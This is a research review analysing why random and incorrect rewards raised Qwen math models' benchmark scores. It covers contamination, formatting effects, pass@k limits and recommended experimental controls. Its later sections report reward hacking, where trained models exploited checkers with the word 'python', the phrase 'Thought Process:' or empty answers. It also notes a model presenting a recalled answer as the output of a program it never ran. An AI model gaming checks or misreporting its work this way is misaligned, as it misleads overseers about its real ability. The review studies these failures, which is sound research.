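All of these tests depend on defining a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This definition assumes much of what the experiments are meant to show, because a question would also meet it if training had taught the model to finish its answer, avoid repeating itself or use a better method.

Some questions also fall into this group by chance. A model that solves a question half the time will get it wrong on the first test and right on the second a quarter of the time, even if training changes nothing. The untrained model's results suggest that this matters, because it scored 78% on the MATH-500 leakage questions, all of which it had, by definition, got wrong earlier. Yan and colleagues interpret the 78% as contamination from before training, but it also means that the untrained model could usually solve these questions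 under slightly different conditions. Similarly, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 39.5% of questions that it should, by definition, have got right.

The comparison with "stable" questions, which the model solved both before and after training, has a related weakness. These questions are probably easier, and a model should be able to solve easy questions even with a few of its layers disturbed. On LiveMathBench, however, the pattern was reversed, and the stable questions were more sensitive. This is a point in favor of the researchers' account, because it shows that the difference doesn't follow automatically from how they sorted the questions. But the LiveMathBench groups must be small, since the trained model solved only 21 of the 100 problems in one test.

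Llama and OLMo are limited as controls because spurious rewards barely helped them or made them worse. Patching cannot restore a gain that did not occur, so the pattern could be missing in these models either because they had no memorized answers to retrieve or because they had not improved. A better control would be a model that improves with spurious rewards on a benchmark it cannot have seen.

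On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as a clean benchmark, the model improved slightly on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. They attribute these gains to format and unused abilities, which could also explain part of the larger improvement on MATH-500.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), another study of a model's internal features, reports that a short period of training mainly strengthened features for operators, mathematical notation and breaks between steps. Amplifying those features without training raised accuracy under strict answer-format rules from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy under more lenient rules changed much less, so most of the gain came from putting answers in a format the grading program could read.

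Some of the neurons Yan and colleagues studied may have a similar role. In the inequality example, amplifying them also made a formatting token the top candidate one layer earlier. If the neurons help the model present its final answer, suppressing them would lower accuracy without affecting any stored solution.

### Memorized solutions that contain code

Wu and colleagues present retrieval as an alternative to Shao and colleagues' explanation that training brings out a habit of reasoning in code. Yet Wu and colleagues print six examples of what they consider memorization by the untrained Qwen models, and five contain Python that the model never ran.

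One example is an AIME 2024 problem about triples of nonnegative integers that add up to 300 and satisfy a second equation. Given only the opening words, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem, proposed a program to try all possible values, and gave the correct output, 601. Such a program would have to check 45,451 pairs of numbers, and the model wrote no intermediate results, so it almost certainly did not get 601 by following the program. It probably recalled the answer and presented it as the program's output.

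The MATH-500 example differs from the other four. The model completed a question about the number of divisors of an expression, simplified the expression to 2ab, and calculated that it has 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 divisors, using a program only to confirm the result. The model had clearly memorized the wording of the question, but it could work out the answer without recalling it.

Retrieval and code reasoning don't exclude each other, because a model can recall a memorized answer and still write out the solution as code. If Alibaba's training data paired competition problems with Python solutions, starting to write code could even help the model recall those solutions. More frequent code and more frequent recall would then both result from the same change.

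The untrained model also used code to solve versions of the base-six problem with different numbers, so code can't be only a cue for stored answers. The evidence from Wu and colleagues and from Yan and colleagues makes it likely that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers some benchmark problems from memory, but it is much weaker evidence that random rewards raise the score by making the model do so more often.

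A more direct test would compare the gains from random rewards on the original MATH-500 problems with the gains on versions with changed numbers. Gains from memorized answers should mostly disappear on the altered problems, while gains from better formatting or a familiar method should remain.

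## Whether strong models gain from random rewards without contamination

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have memorized benchmark answers, but it is also better at mathematics than the Llama and OLMo models that gained little or nothing from random rewards. Chen and colleagues argue that this greater ability explains the difference in gains. They think a model that already does well on the training questions is likely to improve under random rewards whether or not it has seen the benchmark, while a weak model is likely to become unstable. They tested this idea on other models and proposed a mathematical explanation for it.

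### A distilled Llama, QwQ-32B and a smaller Qwen

Chen and colleagues' main example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama 3.1 model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions written by its R1 system. When Chen and colleagues trained it with coin-flip rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, a gain of 55 problems. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and the score dropped sharply. They report that training with clipping produced improvements comparable to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

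They then compared the average improvement over six runs for each of three models. The distilled Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both improved, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. The comparison is imperfect because the 7B model was trained without clipping and the other two were trained with it.

The researchers also trained the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, on the past AIME problems that had done little to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both models improved steadily in the early passes through the data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's small improvement from these problems is evidence that contamination alone is not enough to cause gains, since the model had memorized MATH-500 to the same extent whichever questions it trained on.

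It is less clear that strength explains the gains. The distilled Llama differs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in size, family and earlier fine-tuning, as well as in starting score. Response length may also matter. Models fine-tuned on R1's output tend to write long solutions, and Chen and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens. A response cut off before its answer counts as wrong. The distilled Llama scored 89.1% on MATH-500 in DeepSeek's tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens, so many of its early failures were probably on problems it could solve. A coin-flip reward doesn't favour shorter or better-presented responses, but random changes that happened to produce them would raise the score. Chen and colleagues do not separate this effect from better reasoning.

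They also don't establish that the stronger models were free of contamination. In the main text, they write that the distilled model's base and teacher "both exhibit contamination on MATH500", but in an appendix they call Llama and QwQ uncontaminated families because nobody has reported contamination in them. The first statement may be a slip, since the Llama base model showed little sign of recall in the partial-prompt test. But that test is weak evidence about a distilled model. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B rarely completed benchmark problems after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's output, and it had presumably not forgotten them all. QwQ-32B is also a doubtful example of an uncontaminated model because it comes from the same Alibaba team as Qwen2.5-Math.

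### The reward-misalignment model

To explain why strong models might benefit from random rewards, Chen and colleagues calculate how much useful signal those rewards destroy. For one question with $G$ rollouts, of which $n_c$ are correct, they subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, as GRPO does, and add up the results for the correct rollouts. This sum, taken before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, measures how strongly training favors correct answers. With accurate rewards it is $n_c(1-n_c/G)$.

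The "damage", Δ, is the difference between this total and the total under random rewards. For a fair coin, its mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

The expected damage is 8 × 8/16 = 4 if 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, and 14 × 2/16 = 1.75 if 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues infer that a stronger model loses less signal, so its training should be steadier and more likely to succeed. The table also includes a weak model.

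| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Push with accurate rewards | Average push with random rewards | Expected damage | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

The formula is symmetric, so a model that gets two rollouts right loses as much as one that gets 14 right. The expected damage equals the entire push that accurate rewards would have given, so the average push that remains is zero in every row. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain from accurate rewards, which is no reason to expect it to improve.

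A second result does distinguish strong models from weak ones. Wrong rollouts that get a reward outnumber correct rollouts that miss one in only about 0.03% of draws when 14 rollouts are correct, but in 99.8% when two are. Chen and colleagues take this as a further reason to expect strong models to improve. But their proof shows that the average damage is 1.75 in both cases, and that it stays the same whichever error is more common. The percentages differ because a strong model has more correct rollouts that can miss a reward.

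The variance formula could help explain why, as Chen and colleagues observe, scores fluctuate less during training when a model starts near 70% than when it starts near 50%. But if the model were equally likely to solve every question, the standard deviation of the damage would fall only from 1.00 at 50% to 0.92 at 70%. It would fall further if the strong model got many questions right every time, but it would also fall for a weak model that got many questions wrong every time.

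The formula also fits their experiments poorly. Under the same simplifying assumption, it gives an expected damage of 3.61 for the distilled Llama, which started at 65.6% accuracy, and 3.70 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which started at 36.2% in Shao and colleagues' measurements. These are benchmark scores, not accuracies on the training questions, but they suggest that the formula barely distinguishes the two models whose different results it is supposed to explain. The formula also predicts less damage on hard AIME problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably gets only a few of its 16 rollouts right, than on questions it solves half the time. Yet the hard problems were where the model failed to improve.

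A general result in *Checking the Checkers* leads to the same objection. Suppose a checker rewards wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho^-$. If its errors are otherwise random, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A fair coin rewards half of all answers, right or wrong, so $J$ is zero however good the model is. Strength can still affect how well a model tolerates noise when some signal is left. The survey cites a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. The study found no learning at 50%, where no signal remains on average. It used PPO and flipped the rewards for whole questions, so it doesn't directly repeat the coin-flip experiments, but it suggests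 that tolerating noise and gaining from pure noise are different abilities.

### Two models trained on the same responses

If a strong model benefits from random rewards because it produces better rollouts, then a weaker model trained on those same rollouts should benefit too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tests this with two saved copies of OLMo 2, one from the end of the first stage of pretraining and one from slightly later, early in the second stage. The researchers had each copy answer arithmetic word problems, assigned random rewards to the answers, and trained both copies on both sets of answers with identical rewards. They ran each combination of copy and answer set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

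| Copy that wrote the responses | Copy trained on them | Score before | Mean gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Both copies gained more from the later copy's responses than from the earlier copy's, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' view that rollout quality matters. But rollout quality cannot explain why the later copy gained more than the earlier one from identical responses.

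The 80.0% in the second row comes from a run that gained 66.5 points. The mean gain was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each on average. The difference between the two copies on the earlier copy's responses therefore depends almost entirely on one run. The difference on the later copy's responses is more reliable, because the later copy gained an average of almost 12 points even without its best run.

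A starting score of 13.5% is also very low for a model whose strength is supposed to explain its gains from random rewards. The paper proposes that the important factor is "reachability", the best expected score a model can reach from its present state with a given kind of training and a given budget. Reachability can differ greatly from current accuracy. Two copies of OLMo 2 both scored 3.5% on arithmetic, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

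Reachability describes these differences better than accuracy does, but as an explanation it is partly circular, because the researchers measure it by how much the model improves with training. Supervised fine-tuning with the numbers masked provides some independent support, since it ranked the copies in a similar order without using rewards.

### How well the model fits the task

Wu and colleagues, who wrote *Mirage or Method?* and are a different group from the one that designed RandomCalculation, make a broader claim about strength. They argue that several surprising results in RLVR, including gains from spurious rewards, depend on "model-task alignment", meaning how well a model's existing abilities suit the task. They measure it by pass@k before training. If a model answers a question $n$ times and gets $c$ answers right, the estimate is

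$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the questions. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With four correct answers out of 16, for example, pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or about 73%.

The group tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic, and sorted the combinations of model and task by alignment and contamination. For logic, they trained the models on puzzles from SynLogic, a generated collection with 35 types of task, and used separate SynLogic puzzles as one of the tests. BBEH is a harder version of BBH. KOR-Bench has five categories, which are Operation, Counterfactual, Puzzle, Logic and Cipher.

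| Group's classification | Model and tests | Change with random rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment, possible contamination | Qwen on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 | +16.7, +14.7, +6.7 |
| Strong alignment, no contamination | Qwen on Operation, Counterfactual | +26.4, +13.6 |
| Strong alignment, no contamination | Llama on Operation, Counterfactual | +8.8, +0.8 |
| Weak alignment, no contamination | Llama on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 | −5.7, +1.1, 0.0 |
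| Weak alignment, no contamination | Qwen on SynLogic, BBH, BBEH, Puzzle, Logic, Cipher | +8.7, −12.5, −1.2, +0.4, −1.2, −1.2 |
| Weak alignment, no contamination | Llama on SynLogic, BBH, BBEH, Puzzle, Logic, Cipher | −0.8, −6.5, 0.0, −1.2, −5.2, −4.0 |

Random rewards raised the score in all seven cases of strong alignment, by an average of 12.5 points, though Llama's gain on Counterfactual is too small to be strong evidence. They raised it in only three of the 15 cases of weak alignment, where the score fell by about two points on average. The largest exception is Qwen's score on SynLogic, which rose from 1.5% to 10.2%. A format reward did not improve that score, so the gain does not seem to come from learning the answer format.

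The pattern is more convincing because Qwen could learn these tasks with correct rewards, gaining 41.1 points on SynLogic and 38.4 on the Logic category. The same division appeared when the group trained Qwen only on its failed responses. It reached 68.7% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% from ordinary training, but stayed at 1.5% on SynLogic. Training only on successful responses raised the SynLogic score to 24.8%. Training on a single example also helped Qwen on MATH-500 but barely helped on SynLogic.

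The results with incorrect labels fit the rule less well. Training with these labels lowered scores on Counterfactual by 4.4 points for Qwen and 3.2 for Llama, even though the group considers both models well aligned with it.

The main weakness is the measure of alignment. *Mirage or Method?* gives no numerical cut-off between strong and weak, and its classification does not follow the models' ordinary scores. Before training, Qwen solved 45.2% of BBH, 40.8% of MATH-500, 27.2% of Operation and 17.2% of Counterfactual, yet the paper classes BBH as weak and the other three as strong. The most common of 16 answers was right about 46% of the time for both Llama on MATH-500 and Qwen on Operation, but random rewards lowered Llama's score and raised Qwen's. Pass@k could still separate these cases, since it depends on how much a model's answers vary, but a rule that works only with a particular measure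 of strength is weaker than the claim that strong models gain.

The gains on Operation remain the group's clearest evidence that random rewards can help without contamination. The group has less complete evidence that the other logic tests were clean, because its partial-prompt results cover the five KOR-Bench categories but not SynLogic, BBH or BBEH. BBH dates from 2022, so it could have been in the models' training data.

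Chen and colleagues' evidence on MATH-500 can't replace that result, because a model's strength is hard to separate from its exposure to the benchmark there. Yan and colleagues have the same difficulty with newer models. Of their three comparison models, only Qwen3-8B both reproduced benchmark text and gained greatly from incorrect rewards, and it was also by far the best at mathematics. A weak model that has seen the test would also separate the two explanations. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes closest, but the evidence on it is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards did not help it much, while Shao and colleagues found that they did, though more slowly than with the 7B model.

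## What the results mean for claims about reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about why random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores, but every explanation they offer weakens the common argument that if a model scores higher on a benchmark after training with a new reward, the reward taught it to reason better. The score could also rise because training changes how the model presents its answers, steers it away from a bad habit, or brings out something it has memorized. The increase is evidence about the reward only if training the same way with an uninformative reward doesn't produce it.

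A random-reward run works like the placebo group in a drug trial. It keeps the same questions, prompt, algorithm and number of updates, and removes only the information about which answers are right. In the main experiment by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards added 29.1 points on MATH-500 and random rewards added 21.4, so only the 7.7-point difference is evidence that the correct answers helped.

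The 7.7-point gap between the correct-reward and random-reward runs doesn't measure how much the model learned from correct answers. Both rewards can fix the same faults, in which case subtracting the random-reward gain understates what correct rewards can do. A method could also beat the random run just by teaching the model to finish and box its answers. A run that rewards only format would test for this.

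This matters most for methods that use few labels or none, because they claim that very little information is enough.

### Training on one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. They concluded that the base model already had most of the reasoning ability and that one example could be enough to activate it.

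One of the best training examples asks for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The last step is taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the reference answer is 12.8. The untrained model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training therefore rewarded a slightly wrong answer to a problem the model could mostly solve, and the model's scores on other problems still rose by more than 30 points.

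The team also changed the label and switched off parts of the training objective. One part is an entropy term, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more options and does not depend on rewards. The scores below are each run's best on MATH-500.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 | Gain over 36.0%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original label, 12.8 | 74.8% | 38.8 |
| Accurate label, 12.7 | 73.4% | 37.4 |
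| Wrong label that the model never guesses | 64.4% | 28.4 |
| Wrong label that the model can guess, 4 | 57.0% | 21.0 |
| Entropy term only | 63.4% | 27.4 |
| Every term switched off | 39.8% | 3.8 |

The model earns no reward from a label it never guesses. That leaves mainly the entropy term, which explains why the third and fifth rows are so close. So training with no useful reward produced more than 70% of the full gain. The last row should show no gain, since nothing was changing the model. Its 3.8 points probably come from choosing the best of many noisy measurements.

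The correct reward still helped, taking the model about ten points higher than the entropy term did. Without the entropy term, it reached 71.8%. Using both gave 75.6%, a gain of 39.6 points. This is less than the 63.2 points their separate gains add up to, so the two kinds of training evidently fix many of the same problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better formatting explains a large part of the gain, both for some single examples and for the full training set. In one response they print, the untrained model repeats "Highlight" and never gives an answer.

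Shao and colleagues reran the method for 100 steps on ten models, including Llama and OLMo. The Qwen models improved about as much as they did with ordinary rewards, while most of the others did not improve. Yiping Wang, the first author of the one-example paper, is also a co-author of this study.

Wang and colleagues reported that training on one example raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on two examples raised it to 49.4%, and training on the full set raised it to 43.2%. But ten steps with only the entropy term, and therefore no reward, raised it to 47.8%, which is a larger gain than one example produced.

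Training on one example also looks weaker on AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5-Math. One example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 4.1 points, while the full set raised it by 7.9. The gains were 2.5 and 5.0 points for the 1.5B model trained with PPO, and 2.1 and 6.7 for a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Each difference is small, but the full set produced the larger gain in all three cases. The claim that one example can match more than a thousand seems to hold better on MATH-500 than on new problems.

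A later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), extends the claim beyond mathematics. It reports that training on one well-chosen math problem improves results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works better still. Memorized math answers can't explain gains in other subjects, but better formatting or fewer unfinished responses could, so these results need the same comparison with an uninformative reward.

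### Rewards from the model's own answers

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question many times, and its most common answer becomes the label. These labels change as the model changes, unlike the majority-vote labels in Shao and colleagues' main experiment. According to *Checking the Checkers*, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

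At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose none of 16 rollouts is correct, three answer 210, and the other 13 all give different answers. The label is the most common answer, 210, so three wrong responses get a reward of 1 and the other 13 correctly get 0. The rewards are then 81% accurate, but training makes only a wrong answer more likely. The 92% therefore overstates how much useful information the rewards carried.

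Shao and colleagues reran TTRL and found the same pattern as for one-example training, with strong gains on Qwen models and, with a few exceptions, none on other families. The original TTRL result also comes from a contest whose problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B can partly reproduce from memory, so the 27.3-point gain, or about eight problems, could include memorized answers.

Later studies cited in *Checking the Checkers* suggest that majority voting can help on small sets of questions but tends to fail in long runs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) found that every reward it tested that came from the model itself eventually caused a collapse on large training sets, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The model's reward kept rising because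 its answers agreed with each other more often.

An average score can hide this damage, because a model can score higher by answering some problems more reliably even as it stops finding the right answer to others. In a 2026 study of TTRL, Lin and colleagues pooled results from three models and found that the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

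Majority voting has done better with an outside check. *JURY-RL* (Chen, X. and colleagues, 2026) accepted the majority answer only if a proof-checking program could verify it. For three models, its average score over nine benchmarks matched that of training with correct answers (35.40 and 35.56 in one case). This supports using votes to propose answers, but the proof checker supplies information about correctness that TTRL lacks.

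In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues claim that a model can learn to reason when it is rewarded for being certain of its own output, which doesn't require a vote. According to *Checking the Checkers*, training with this reward stayed stable for 150 steps when the model being trained also measured the certainty, but two other groups saw it collapse in longer runs. When a frozen copy measured the certainty, the model learned to exploit the reward near step 100. The audit by Chandak and colleagues had already found that several papers on confidence rewards reported starting scores that were too low.

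A confidence reward concentrates the model's choices, while the entropy term in Wang and colleagues' experiment spreads them out. If training in either direction can raise a Qwen model's score, a gain from a confidence reward doesn't show that confidence improves reasoning.

### Real gains and new abilities

People often treat two questions about RLVR as one. The first is whether a gain is real, meaning it would also appear on new problems of the same kind and under a reasonable prompt. The second is whether the training added an ability or made the model use one it already had.

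Training can improve a model without teaching it anything new. A model that stops repeating itself and starts finishing its solutions will do better on new problems as well as old ones. That gain is useful even if the model could already solve the same problems on some attempts. Recalling benchmark answers raises the score but doesn't help on new problems. The random-reward results bear mainly on whether RLVR teaches new abilities, because they show how easily a benchmark score can rise without any new information. They fit the view that RLVR draws out existing abilities, but they can't show that correct rewards never do more.

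Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed the second question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by comparing pass@k before and after RLVR. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. The researchers concluded that training made models find correct answers more efficiently but didn't let them solve problems that the base model couldn't, and that it narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

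Pass@k is less reliable at large k because a model can sometimes guess the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even uniformly random guessing would produce the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A base model that produces varied but poorly reasoned answers can therefore look more capable than it is, unless someone checks the reasoning.

The strongest counterevidence comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They report higher pass@k than the starting model on many tasks, including some that the starting model failed regardless of the number of attempts. The earlier results may therefore partly reflect short runs on a narrow set of problems. However, the starting model was a distilled Qwen model, so the finding needs to be replicated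 in other model families.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next generation of the Allen Institute's open models, describes applying RLVR directly to the base model. The developers used 13,300 math problems that they had checked for overlap with the evaluation sets and with the model's earlier training data. Scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose quickly in the first couple of hundred steps and then more slowly. Pass@32 also improved, which the developers take as a sign that training pushed the model beyond its initial capabilities.

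Thirty-two attempts per problem are too few to show that training taught a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 32 attempts about 48% of the time. If training raises that chance to 10%, pass@32 doubles to about 97%, even though the untrained model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 256 attempts.

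Wu and colleagues found better evidence of learning on newly generated arithmetic, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This result also shows why it is hard to distinguish new abilities from old ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training makes each step 90% reliable, it will solve the problem 35% of the time. Measured by pass@256, this looks like a new ability, but the model could already do each step. Some of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, which more experiments won't settle.

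### Why accurate rewards still matter

The random-reward results don't show that a faulty checker is good enough. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, OLMo2-7B clearly improved only with rewards based on correct answers, and even Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best with them. Chen and colleagues conclude that controlling entropy can stabilize training but can't replace a genuine reward.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and lists the cause of the spurious-reward gains as an open question. Its main conclusion about ordinary training is that the damage from these errors depends less on how often the checker is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the checker's mistakes.

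Random reward errors mostly slow training down. Plesner and colleagues (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, flipped the rewards for whole groups of responses to coding problems. The best validation reward stayed within two points of the clean run when they flipped up to 15% of the groups. Flipping the rewards for 10% of individual responses lowered it more, by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Rad and colleagues (2026) tested a much noisier checker, which kept only 30% of the useful signal. Models scored 16.0 when the checker mostly erred by rejecting good programs and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting bad ones, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards.

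Errors that a model can exploit are far more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues trained models on generated arithmetic tasks with a checker that also accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A similar reward had helped Qwen2.5-Math in Shao and colleagues' experiments, probably because that model usually reached a good answer when it wrote code. Rewarding a surface feature can help or harm a model, depending on what else the model tends to do when it produces that feature.

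Language models that act as judges are also easy to exploit. In one experiment the review cites, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty responses, which the judge also accepted.

A random reward has no loophole for the model to exploit. This makes it a useful control, but it also means that gains under random rewards are weak evidence of what will happen when a checker has a consistent weakness.

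The closest comparison for Shao and colleagues' incorrect-label reward is a 2026 study by Zhu and Kang, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. Averaged over five math benchmarks, the loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With these labels, pass@k also fell below the untrained model's for every k above 1, so the trained model was less likely to find the right answer in several attempts.

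The same study found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. Some reference answers were incomplete, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognize that two forms of an answer were equivalent. If a similar share of Shao and colleagues' incorrect labels were right, their reward carried more information about correctness than the word "incorrect" implies. This could explain part of the 24.1-point gain, though nobody seems to have checked those labels.

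### Which controls rule out what

The dispute shows the need for five controls. Each tests a different explanation for a higher score, so a study that uses only one leaves the other four explanations untested.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random-reward run with the same settings | A gain that needs no information about correctness | Whether a better reward taught more than answer format |
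| Several model families | A gain that depends on one family's pretraining | Why the method fails on the others |
| Benchmarks newer than the model | Recall of the test problems | Whether a small gain reflects a harder test |
| Well-prompted baseline | A gain that a better prompt gives without training | Whether the prompt and the training fix the same faults |
| Repeated seeds | A lucky or unlucky run | A flaw that every run shares |

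Random-reward controls need repeated seeds because a single run is unreliable. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, only half of the random-reward runs from one copy of OLMo 2 improved greatly. A team that ran one such control would have had an even chance of missing the effect and declaring its own gain genuine. If half of all runs succeed, five runs reduce the chance of missing the effect to about 3%. At the scale Shao and colleagues used, five runs each for the real and random rewards would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, which is feasible for many groups with a small model but not a large one.

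Judging by the run with every term switched off, reporting the best checkpoint of each run can also add several points. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the way a program extracts answers can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. A fair comparison therefore uses the same prompt, answer checker and stopping rule for the original model, the trained model and the control.

New benchmarks also become less reliable over time. AIME 2025 was a clean test for Qwen2.5-Math, but its problems may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. Generated problems avoid this but usually cover a narrow range of skills. When a model's training data is open, as OLMo's is, researchers can instead search it for the test problems.

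*Olmo 3* used a random-reward run as a control for contamination. The developers trained their base model on the same problems as before but assigned each response a random reward. Performance stayed flat or fell on every benchmark they tested. They reasoned that random rewards would have brought out any memorized answers, so they took the result as evidence that they had removed the test problems from the training data.

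The experiment shows that the gains from correct rewards do not appear when the reward carries no information, a comparison that most RLVR papers lack. But it is a weak test for contamination. OLMo 2's training data contained text from many MATH-500 problems, but random rewards still failed to raise its score, so a flat result doesn't prove that a model's data is clean. A gain doesn't prove contamination either, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* found large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic, starting from copies of OLMo-3-7B saved late in its second stage of training.

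The prompt may also have contributed to the flat result. The *Olmo 3* developers chose a simple prompt because the untrained model did well with it, and they removed special answer formatting from the test questions. When a model is already well prompted, random changes have less to fix than they did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its default prompt.

By October 2026, studies had adopted these controls unevenly. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, though some may also have used others. The review calls the evidence narrow because most tasks are mathematical, few models exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single seed. It recommends that future studies report more than one model family, random and format rewards as baselines, benchmarks newer than the model, a test for contamination, and the variation between seeds.

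Some work from 2026 already meets much of this standard. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses generated problems, models from several families, and between four and 32 seeds in its main experiments. But it is a study of random rewards, so its use of them is weak evidence of wider adoption. A better test is whether papers that propose a new reward compare it with a random one. The field has more reason than most to make this comparison, because 44 of 46 training studies still use Qwen.
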